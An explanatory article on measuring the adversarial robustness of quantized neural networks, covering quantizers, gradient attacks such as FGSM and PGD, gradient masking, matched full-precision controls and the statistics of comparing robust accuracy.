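# Measuring the adversarial robustness of quantized neural networks with white-box attacks

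## What a quantized network computes and how a gradient attack works

A quantized neural network stores each of its numbers in a few bits, commonly eight and sometimes only one, instead of the 32-bit floating point used in ordinary training. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory these numbers need to a quarter, which is why phones, drones and sensors run such networks. An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to an input, such as an image, until the network gives a wrong answer. A network is adversarially robust to the extent that such changes fail.

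In a binary network, all weights and activations (the values one layer passes to the next) are −1 or +1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) reported in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that these networks withstood some attacks better than full-precision (32-bit) models. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that image classifiers with activations of five bits or fewer were easier to fool than full-precision models. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) concluded in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* that quantization offers no robust protection.

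Later papers still disagree. *Recti-Q* (2026), on perception in small robots, cites evidence that quantization can worsen adversarial vulnerability, while *Breaking TinyML* (2026), on networks for very small devices, cites evidence that 8-bit networks resist some attacks better than full-precision networks do. At least part of the disagreement comes from the attacks used. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) showed that binary networks only appeared robust to standard gradient attacks. Explaining how an attack can fail in this way requires some arithmetic.

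### The quantizer

A quantizer is the function that rounds a weight, an activation or an input to one of a few allowed values. The usual kind spaces those values evenly, and the distance between two neighbours is the step, s. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, define it with two more numbers, the bit-width b and the zero point z, which is the integer that stands for real zero. For a real number x the quantizer first computes an integer,

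q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

and then the real value which that integer represents,

x̂ = s · (q − z).

The clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 2ᵇ − 1 with 2ᵇ − 1. The representable values therefore run from −s·z to s·(2ᵇ − 1 − z), an interval called the clipping range. An engineer chooses this range, often from the smallest and largest values in sample data. The range determines the step, which *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) gives as the width of the range divided by 2ᵇ − 1.

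For example, with three bits and a clipping range from −0.5 to 1.25, the width is 1.75, so the step is 1.75 / 7 = 0.25 and the zero point is 2.

| x | x / s | rounded | q | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | 1.44 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 1.52 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1.90 | 7.60 | 8 | 7 (clamped from 10) | 1.25 |

The function maps the inputs 0.30 and 0.36 to the same value, which removes a perturbation of 0.06, but it maps 0.36 and 0.38 to values 0.25 apart, which enlarges a perturbation of 0.02 more than tenfold. The same function can therefore support either intuition about robustness, and Lin and colleagues observed both effects in a trained network, depending on the size of the perturbation.

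Rounding a value inside the range changes it by at most half a step, here 0.125. The last row shows the other kind of error, clipping, which changes the value by 0.65. A wider range reduces clipping but makes the step larger. More bits help reduce both errors. At eight bits, the same range has a step of about 0.007. The zero point lets the integers represent zero exactly, which *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) requires because networks routinely pad image borders with zeros.

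### Three choices that "quantized" leaves open

"Quantized" can mean that a network rounds only its weights and leaves its activations in floating point (weight-only quantization), or that it rounds both (full quantization). Bernhard and colleagues trained networks of each kind at one, two, three and four bits. They left the input layer and the last layer unquantized even in their fully quantized models.

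Whether a network quantizes its weights or its activations matters a great deal to an attacker. Weights are constant once training ends, so rounding them produces an ordinary network with different constants, whose output still changes gradually with the input. Activations lie on the path from input to output, so once a quantizer rounds all of them at some layer, the output can only stay constant or jump as the input changes. Gupta and Ajanthan divide the conflicting literature roughly this way, into claims that networks with quantized weights are robust and findings that networks with quantized activations are vulnerable. The division is not clean, though, because the binary networks of Galloway and colleagues quantized both weights and activations.

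Quantization methods also differ in when they round. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a network after training, without retraining it. The effect on accuracy can vary widely even at eight bits, so two models labeled "8-bit PTQ" may have little in common. When Nagel and colleagues quantized ResNet50, a standard image classifier, its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs fell only from 76.07% to 75.87%. Their MobileNetV2, a classifier for mobile phones, fell from 71.72% to 0.12% under plain 8-bit rounding, and recovered to 71.19% after they rescaled the weights across layers and corrected the biases.

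Quantization-aware training (QAT) applies rounding in the forward pass during training or fine-tuning, so the weights adapt to it. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that QAT often recovers the accuracy that PTQ loses, especially at four bits and below. Most implementations keep full-precision master weights, round a copy of them for each forward pass, and apply the updates to the master weights.

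The arithmetic may also differ between the simulated model and the deployed one. QAT normally simulates quantization in floating point. The software computes x̂ as a floating-point number that lies on the grid, then continues in floating point. A phone's integer chip never computes x̂. In the scheme of Jacob and colleagues, it multiplies 8-bit integers, adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator, rescales the sum with an integer multiplication and a bit shift, and rounds the result to 8 bits. They designed the simulation to match this computation closely, but it remains an approximation, and Nagel and colleagues warn that even adding the outputs of two layers is difficult to simulate accurately. Gradient attacks normally run on the simulated model because standard software can compute gradients there.

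### Adversarial inputs, norms and access

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a distance ε (the budget) of a natural input x and that the model misclassifies. The definition assumes that such a small change does not alter the true class, so the error is the model's.

Most work measures the distance with one of three norms of the difference x′ − x:

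- L0 counts how many input values changed.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

A CIFAR-10 test image has three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 in total. If each value runs from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by 0.03 gives an L0 of 3,072, an L2 of about 1.66 and an L∞ of 0.03. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in every norm. The first change is much larger than the second by L0 but much smaller by L∞, so a budget is meaningful only if the norm and the pixel scale are both stated. Many papers write ε = 8 for pixels that run from 0 to 255, which is about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1.

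A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full scores or just the predicted class. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume white-box access, following the old security principle that a design should not depend on secrecy. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. The distinction is less clear on embedded devices, where, as Bernhard and colleagues point out, an attacker may know a network's full architecture but not how the device implements it.

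### One step along the gradient

White-box attackers usually work with the loss, J, the number that training pushes down and that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. The attacker wants a change η to the input that raises J as far as the budget allows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss near x with its linear approximation,

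J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to input value i. Under an L∞ budget each ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. Each product gᵢηᵢ is then largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)).

One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The method uses only their signs, so a slope of 0.000001 moves an input value as far as a slope of 10.

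A linear classifier shows why such small changes do damage. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 1,000 input values, every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, and a positive score means class A. With ε = 0.03, the attacker moves each input value by 0.03 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, so all 1,000 lower it by 0.6. If an input's score was 0.4, it drops to −0.2 and the predicted class changes. If the attacker chose the direction of each move at random, the effects would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only about 0.02. The largest shift the attacker can cause grows with the number of input values, while the L∞ size of the change stays at 0.03.

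For a linear model the approximation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes along the step, so the direction that was best at the start may be poor by the end. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many regions, each with a different linear function, and that a line in a random direction tends to cross fewer.

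### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) answers this by recomputing the slopes as it goes. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for an L∞ budget, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) ).

Here α is the step size of the attack, not of the quantizer, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, that means clipping each value separately. For example, a pixel might start at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the attack has raised it to 107 and the slope is still positive, the update gives 109 and the projection sets it back to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the pixel moves to 106. Under an L2 budget, the attack uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, and if the whole change is longer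 than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, because the loss right around a natural image can be misleadingly flat or sharply curved. Evaluators often repeat the attack from several random starts and count it as successful if any of them works. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though they granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. This is good evidence for the full-precision networks they studied, whose gradients were informative.

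### Why the measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Evaluators want to know the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget, which may be lower. Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 1,000 clean images and PGD fools it on another 500. Its measured robust accuracy is 44%. The 500 errors are proven, since anyone can feed the altered images to the model and see them. For the remaining 440 images, PGD found no change that causes an error, but one may still exist. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from zero to 44%.

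Ordinary test accuracy has no such bias, because a random sample can err in either direction. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed how much a weak attack can overestimate robustness. Under their stronger attack, the score of one defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers fell from the 75% in its original evaluation to below 10%, and that of a defence for ImageNet classifiers fell from 75% to 0%. The defended models had been just as vulnerable in the original evaluations, but the earlier attacks had failed to reveal this. Adding attacks can only tighten the bound, which is why AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four. It counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

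Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. This is a bigger problem for comparisons than for single scores, because two upper bounds don't establish which model is more robust. If a quantized model scores 40% and its full-precision counterpart 20%, the quantized model may be more robust, or the attack may work less well on it.

Quantization gives a specific reason to suspect the attack, because the graph of a quantizer is a staircase. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Training has the same problem and gets around it with the straight-through estimator (STE), a backward pass that treats rounding as the identity, usually within the clipping range. An attack that uses the true derivative of the rounding gets no useful gradient. If the three-bit quantizer from the table is applied to the linear score, the clean score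 of 0.4 becomes 0.5 and the attacked score of −0.2 becomes −0.25, so the class still flips. But the slope of the rounded score is zero for all 1,000 inputs. FGSM uses the sign of the slope, which is also zero, so it returns the image unchanged. PGD stays at its random starting point, where the score before rounding typically differs from the clean score by about 0.01. An evaluator would count this input as robust, although a change of 0.03 per value is enough to change its class.

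## Choosing the models and the score to compare

A quantized network and its full-precision counterpart usually differ in more than bit-width. Engineers who quantize a network often retrain it, change its activation function or leave some layers unrounded, and any of these can change how the network responds to an attack. To attribute a difference in robustness to bit-width, an evaluator needs a full-precision control that went through the same steps as the quantized model, except the rounding.

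With PTQ, the control is the network as it was before rounding. With QAT, the quantized network has had extra training, so the control should be a second copy of the original network that gets the same extra training, on the same data and for the same length of time, with the quantizers switched off.

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compares small networks that classify imagined movements from EEG recordings (electrical signals picked up at the scalp), keeping the data, architecture and attack fixed and changing only the compression method. Quantizing to 8 bits barely changed one network's accuracy under PGD, which was 22.83% at full precision, 22.57% with PTQ and 22.52% with QAT. The three versions' clean accuracies (accuracies without an attack) were within 0.1 points of each other. Many published comparisons are much less closely matched.

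### What has to match

Architecture and size are the first things to consider, because larger networks tend to gain more from training against attacks. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained several CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same recipe. ResNet-18 reached 53.58% accuracy under PGD, and the much larger WRN-34-10 reached 56.60%. Designers of very low-bit networks sometimes widen them to recover accuracy, and an evaluator could then mistake the benefit of width for a benefit of rounding. An evaluator could also blame rounding for the effect of a narrow network. Galloway and colleagues found that an adversarially trained binary network trailed its full-precision counterpart by 13 points when both were narrow and matched it when both were wide.

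The training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Pang and colleagues listed the settings behind 21 earlier methods and found training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and a fivefold range in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. In their own tests, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Replacing the usual optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, with AdamW lowered accuracy under PGD from 53.58% to 46.58%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point, so an evaluator who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the mismatch. QAT methods often come with their own optimizer and learning rate, so it is easy to train the two models with different settings by mistake. Robust accuracy on test images can also peak and then decline as training continues, so a few extra epochs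 of QAT may take a model past its peak. The same rule for choosing the final checkpoint should therefore apply to both models.

Quantization often introduces a new activation function as well. The common ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its output lacks the upper limit that a quantizer needs. ReLU6 caps the output at 6, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. Two of the three QAT methods benchmarked in *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) have a built-in cap: DoReFa clips activations to between 0 and 1, and PACT learns the upper limit during training. A cap restricts how far a perturbation can push a value, and its zero slope beyond the limit can stall a gradient attack. Both effects also occur in a 32-bit network with the same cap, so the control needs the cap too. The effect of the activation function can be large even without rounding.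 Pang and colleagues measured 49.12% accuracy under PGD with tanh and 53.58% with ReLU, although they also had to lower the weight decay for the tanh network to train well.

Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the component that supposedly provides the robustness, here the rounding, and attacking what is left. If the remaining network still looks robust, something else is probably blocking the attack.

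Scaling factors are the most extreme example. A binary network adds up many values of −1 and +1, so its outputs can become very large, and some designers multiply them by a small constant to compensate. Galloway and colleagues trained binary networks for handwritten digits with and without such a constant, which was learned during training. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3, the widest network kept 78% accuracy without the constant and 16% with it, about the same as the full-precision network's 17%. Both binary networks used the same rounding, so the 62-point gap came from the constant, which affects the gradients that FGSM relies on.

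Galloway and colleagues, like Bernhard and colleagues, left the first layer in floating point. A rounded first layer may absorb some small input changes that an unrounded one would pass on, so two "4-bit" networks can respond differently to the same perturbation. Bits can also vary between layers. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, rounded the weights of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to three bits in every layer, and clean accuracy fell from 87.27% to 19.84%. When they gave selected layers extra bits, it recovered to 83.66%. The scores under attack followed the same pattern, although both networks could be described as having "about three bits" per weight.

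PTQ also requires a choice of calibration data, the sample inputs from which the software sets each clipping range. If these inputs are few or unrepresentative, the range may be too narrow, and many activations are then clipped. The STE usually passes no gradient through clipped activations, so the model can seem robust because it was poorly calibrated. Calibrating on test images would also bias the result, by fitting the quantizer to the evaluation inputs. Rehman and Shafique calibrated on training data only.

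Preprocessing can change the attack without anyone noticing. Many pipelines subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. If an evaluator applies ε = 0.03 before this step for one model and after it for the other, the second attack can change each original pixel by only about 0.0075. Deployed models may also use a different image decoder or resizing method. Xiao and colleagues treat such differences as a separate source of error and test three decoders and seven resizing methods. A comparison of bit-widths should use the same decoder and resizing method for every model.

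### Adversarial training and its place in the pipeline

Of all the parts of the recipe, the one with the largest effect is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked inputs. At each step the software attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Written as a formula, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimize

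mean over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct class of image x and δ is the perturbation. Ordinary training minimizes the same mean with δ fixed at zero. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so PGD approximates it. That makes the method expensive: with seven PGD steps, each update needs seven more backward passes. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, reserve the term for training that starts from random weights. When training starts from an already trained network and lasts only a few epochs, they call it adversarial fine-tuning.

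An engineer can apply adversarial training before quantization, during QAT, at both stages or not at all. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed that this choice explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. They used one architecture, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10, and started from random weights, a network with standard training or one with adversarial training. They then applied PTQ, QAT on clean images or QAT with adversarial training, at two to eight bits for both weights and activations. QAT ran for 60 epochs from a trained network and for 200 from random weights. They measured every model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD. The table gives some of their results at ε = 8/255, as clean accuracy / robust accuracy in percent.

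| Starting weights | Quantization | 4-bit | 8-bit | 32-bit control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PTQ | 87.91 / 0.02 | 91.98 / 0.00 | 92.15 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial | PTQ | 76.16 / 47.84 | 76.95 / 46.58 | 77.06 / 46.43 |
| Adversarial | QAT, clean images | 88.95 / 0.10 | 90.48 / 0.03 | 90.93 / 0.00 |
| Random | QAT, adversarial | 72.17 / 45.83 | 74.41 / 46.79 | 76.30 / 46.83 |
| Standard | QAT, adversarial | 64.95 / 50.29 | 67.23 / 36.89 | 70.65 / 41.25 |
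| Adversarial | QAT, adversarial | 76.18 / 48.48 | 77.41 / 47.36 | 77.46 / 46.34 |

Robust accuracy ranges from roughly zero to 50% depending on the pipeline. Within most pipelines, reducing precision from 32 bits to four changes it by about two percentage points or less.

The third row shows why the 32-bit control is needed. An adversarially trained full-precision network has 46.43% robust accuracy, and the 8-bit model made from it by QAT on clean images has 0.03%. The same fine-tuning without rounding gives 0.00%, so the loss came entirely from the clean images. Without the control, an evaluator could wrongly attribute it to quantization. Thorsteinsson and colleagues found the same effect with a larger network, ResNet-18. After 8-bit PTQ, an adversarially trained model had 58.08% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images reduced this to 3.98%, whereas adversarial fine-tuning left it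 at 57.23%. A quantized model with standard training reached 60.03% after adversarial fine-tuning, so the order of the steps mattered less than whether the last one included attacks.

The direction of the bit-width effect also depends on the pipeline. As the bits decrease, robust accuracy rises slightly in the second and last rows and falls slightly in the fourth. For the second row, Li and colleagues write that robustness decreases with bit-width, but their reported robust accuracy rises from 46.43% at 32 bits to 47.84% at four. The fifth row shows no consistent direction, with the 8-bit model about four points less robust than the control and the 4-bit model nine points more robust. Such a jump could come from an unstable training run or an attack that failed at four bits, so without repeated runs it is weak evidence about rounding.

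Li and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, in which the quantized network learns to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. At eight bits, the quantized networks scored 13 points below their 32-bit controls when they started from standard weights, 6 points below when they started from random weights, and 0.3 points above when they started from adversarially trained weights. Evaluators who used the same method, teacher and bit-width but different starting weights could therefore have disagreed about whether quantization harms robustness.

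The pattern changes again at a much smaller perturbation budget, ε = 1/255. Under PGD, rounding the activations to two bits raised the robust accuracy of networks trained by QAT on clean images by 33 points, while rounding only the weights raised it by 7. Xiao and colleagues also found that robustness increased as the bits decreased in QAT models without adversarial training. However, gradient-based attacks are also most likely to fail in this setting, because rounding the activations blocks the gradient. Li and colleagues checked their results with AutoAttack, but three of its four component attacks also need gradients.

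The choice of pipeline can clearly produce contradictory results, but it is less certain that it produced the ones in the literature, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiments with matched pipelines. Their sorting of those studies is also not fully reliable, because they list Xiao and colleagues among those who found robustness falling with bit-width, when Xiao and colleagues reported the reverse.

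Another disagreement probably comes from the quantizer. Song, Ranjan and Li found that rounding weights lowers clean accuracy more in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. In Li and colleagues' PTQ results at four bits, the standard network lost 4.2 points and the adversarially trained one lost only 0.9. But Li and colleagues used a method with finer steps where most values lie, while the collapse Song, Ranjan and Li reported came from uniform three-bit quantization.

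The wider literature is similarly uneven. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews studies of quantization and of pruning, which removes weights. Its table lists only six quantization studies, and their baselines mostly differ. Galloway and colleagues compared binary networks with ordinary full-precision ones. Rakin and colleagues (2018) used adversarially trained full-precision networks as their baseline. Wijayanto and colleagues (2019) used other compressed models, so their result cannot show how robust quantized networks are relative to full-precision ones. One of the six studies measured robustness to blur, noise and weather rather than to attacks.

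Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that quantization alone has had both good and bad effects on robustness, while several studies that combined it with adversarial training reported improvements. They also found fairly consistent evidence that robustness drops before accuracy does as compression increases past some point. Some of the reviewed researchers say this is because robustness needs more capacity than accuracy. However, most pruned networks were more robust when researchers retrained them afterwards. The two studies with the most favourable results for pruning alone both retrained their networks, and neither used PGD.

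### Three scores for one attack

Even with well-matched models, the ranking can depend on the score. Rounding causes some errors without any attacker. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, show this for a single layer with weights W and input x. If rounding changes the weights by ΔW and the attacker changes the input by Δx, the layer's output changes by

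(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx.

The first term comes from the attack, the second from rounding alone, and the third, which is usually much smaller, from the two combined. Robust accuracy counts all these errors equally, including those the attack did not cause.

Attack success among correctly classified inputs separates them. It is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors:

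attack success = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy.

The formula assumes that an image the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. This is reasonable because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. Suppose model A has 95% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, and model B has 80% and 38%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
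| Robust accuracy | 40% | 38% |
| Attack success among correctly classified images | 57.9% | 52.5% |
| Errors under attack among all images | 60% | 62% |

Model A has higher robust accuracy, but the attack has a lower success rate on model B. Out of 1,000 images, A classifies 950 correctly before the attack, and the attack causes it to misclassify 550 of them. B classifies 800 correctly, and the attack causes it to misclassify 420 of them. A is better for someone who must deploy one of the two and expects every input to be attacked, because it classifies 400 attacked images correctly and B classifies 380, and A's lead is larger if attacks are rare.

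Attack success may suit the question of whether quantization makes a network easier to fool, but each model is scored only on the images it classifies correctly, and the weaker model's are probably easier. Suppose model A correctly classifies all 800 images that model B does, plus 150 harder ones. If the attack succeeds on all 150 harder images, and on 400 of the shared images for A and 420 for B, its success rate is 57.9% against A and 52.5% against B. On the shared images alone, it is 50% against A and still 52.5% against B. The comparison is therefore fairer if it uses only images that both models classify correctly without an attack. Attack success can also be low because a model barely works, as with an over-pruned EEG network of Rehman and Shafique that had 26% accuracy without an attack and 24% with one. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report clean accuracy in any case, which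 also lets readers compute attack success from robust accuracy.

Names for these scores vary between papers. Xiao and colleagues define "attack success rate" as one minus robust accuracy (the last row of the table), which makes B look worse than A. They also use the formula above, which they call "adversarial attack impact".

Mean distortion is used with attacks that have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that causes an error. These attacks should eventually succeed on every image, so their success rate is uninformative, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median size of the change instead. A larger mean suggests a more robust model, but like robust accuracy, the measured mean is only an upper bound on the true value.

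A mean distance can also hide how robust a model is at a particular budget. Suppose half of one model's images need a change of 0.01 and the other half 0.07, while all of a second model's images need 0.035. The first model has the higher mean, 0.04 against 0.035, but at a budget of 0.03 an attacker fools it on half the images and never fools the second model. Reporting the full list of distances avoids this problem, because the share above any ε is the robust accuracy at that budget. Evaluators also need a consistent rule for images the model misclassifies before any attack, whose distance is zero, and for images on which the attack finds no adversarial example. Dropping the latter removes the images on which a model did best.

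### The worst case for each image

Evaluators who run several attacks often compute robust accuracy separately for each one and report the lowest. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses an example with two images to show that this can greatly overstate robustness. One attack breaks only the first image and another breaks only the second, so each has an error rate of 50%. But an attacker can choose the attack after seeing the image and break both. With n images and n attacks that each break a different image, the reported error rate would be 1/n, while the true rate would be 100%.

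The remedy is to count an image as broken if any attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does, and then average over the images. The correction is often small. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the combined score for six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks was at most 0.24 points below the score from the best single attack. Those networks were full-precision, and gradient attacks worked well on them. The correction could be larger for a quantized network, because a gradient attack may fail on images that a gradient-free attack breaks.

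Combining attack results per image also gives a single score for comparing two models when one looks better under one attack and worse under another. The comparison must use the same attacks with the same effort on both models, or the model attacked less will look more robust. The separate scores for each attack are still worth keeping because, as Goodfellow notes, they can help diagnose gradient masking.

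### How many images and how many training runs

Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often test only part of the test set. The result then depends on which images they picked. If the robust accuracy p comes from n randomly chosen images, its standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For p = 0.40 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0155, or about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 43%. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lowers the standard error to about 0.5 points, but it does not reduce the bias from a weak attack.

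Now suppose a full-precision model scores 40% and a quantized one 38%, each on its own random sample of 1,000 images. The errors of the two scores combine to a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference, so a gap of 2 points means little. Using the same images for both models helps a great deal, because most images are easy for both or hard for both, and those say nothing about which model is better. For example:

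| | Quantized model correct | Quantized model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model correct | 350 | 50 |
| Full-precision model wrong | 30 | 570 |

The scores are still 40% and 38%, but the models' results differ on only 80 images. The standard error of the difference is now √(80 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 0.9 points. If the models were equally robust, each of those 80 images would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time. This is McNemar's test. It requires each model's result on every image, so evaluators should save those results as well as the totals.

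A paired test on images compares two particular trained networks. A general claim about bit-width must also hold across training runs, because changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, produces a different network. The resulting variation in robust accuracy can be small for adversarially trained networks. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points over five runs on CIFAR-10, and *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports 0.15 points on a version of CIFAR-100 with uneven classes.

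The variation between seeds can also be very large. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits that differed only in their seeds. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget. The networks' clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but at ε = 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of this variation may reflect networks that are harder to verify rather than easier to fool, because the verifier had only five minutes per image. The average share also fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, and when it changes this quickly with the budget, small differences between networks can produce large differences in score. With that much variation,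 even ten independent runs of a quantized model and ten of its control would leave a standard error of about 13 points on the difference between their average scores.

An evaluator can also use pairing here by making the quantized model and its control from the same trained network, repeating this for several seeds, and analysing the difference within each pair. Rehman and Shafique trained with three seeds for each of nine people, averaged the results over seeds for each person, and compared the compression methods person by person. They treated the nine people as the independent observations because three runs on one person's recordings are not independent tests of the method.

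## Getting a gradient through a quantizer

A gradient attack needs a nonzero gradient, but if a network rounds all its activations at some layer, its gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. An evaluator can differentiate the rounding anyway, attack a copy of the network without the rounding, treat the rounding as the identity in the backward pass, or replace it there with a smoother function. This choice can determine whether the attack succeeds. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with coarsely quantized inputs that had kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack. Using a different gradient and the same perturbation budget, they reduced its accuracy to 0%.

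The problem arises in networks that round activations or inputs. Weight-only quantization avoids it because it puts no quantizer between the input and the loss.

### Differentiating the rounding itself

Suppose a network has a single quantizer Q. Let u be the value that enters it and û = Q(u) the value that leaves it. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the input x is

∂J/∂x = ∂J/∂û · Q′(u) · ∂u/∂x.

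The middle factor is zero except at the jumps, so the product is zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and PGD stays at its random start. The software may report no error, so the evaluator can mistake the model's accuracy on clean or randomly noised images for its robust accuracy.

If every path from input to output runs through a quantizer, the whole gradient is zero, which is easy to spot. The error is harder to notice in networks with shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, because a design may leave the shortcuts in floating point. The gradient then accounts only for the shortcuts and ignores every path with a quantizer on it. The attack still changes the image and fools the model on some inputs, so it appears to work.

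Estimating the slope from the model's outputs can fail too. An attacker might change the input slightly, run the model again and divide the difference in output by the size of the change. *David and Goliath* (2024), which tests quantized networks for small devices, describes a model whose output stayed the same after such changes, so the estimated gradient was zero. Adversarial inputs generated from the floating-point version of the network cut the same model's accuracy to 29.9%.

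### Attacking an unrounded copy

Crafting inputs on the floating-point version and testing them on the quantized one is a transfer attack:

```
x′ = PGD(unrounded copy, x, ε)
count x as broken if the quantized model misclassifies x′
```

After PTQ, the unrounded copy is the original network. After QAT, the evaluator can make the copy by switching the quantizers off and using the master weights. The copy's gradients are exact, but the copy computes a different function from the model under test, and the attack never uses that model's output. The two functions are usually close at eight bits but can differ greatly at two or three bits, and a QAT network may then classify poorly without rounding.

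A transfer attack can be much weaker or much stronger than a direct attack. Galloway and colleagues trained a small, smooth substitute network to imitate each of their digit classifiers, attacked the substitute with FGSM at ε = 0.3, and tested the resulting images on the original classifier. The table gives accuracy for the widest networks, and the binary network shown is the version without a scaling constant.

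| | Direct FGSM | FGSM images from a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision network | 17% | 73% |
| Binary network | 78% | 39% |

The binary network would appear 61 points ahead if tested only with direct attacks, but 34 points behind if tested only with transferred images. The direct attack did badly on the binary network partly because the network's large outputs shrank the gradients.

An unrounded copy resembles its target more closely than a separately trained substitute does, but even small differences in precision can weaken a transferred attack. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports that when PTQ rounds an adversarially trained network to several precisions, attacks crafted at one precision transfer poorly to the others. Transfer attacks may therefore be least reliable on adversarially trained networks. If the evaluator attacks the full-precision control directly and the quantized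 model only by transfer, the comparison also favors the quantized model, which faces the weaker attack.

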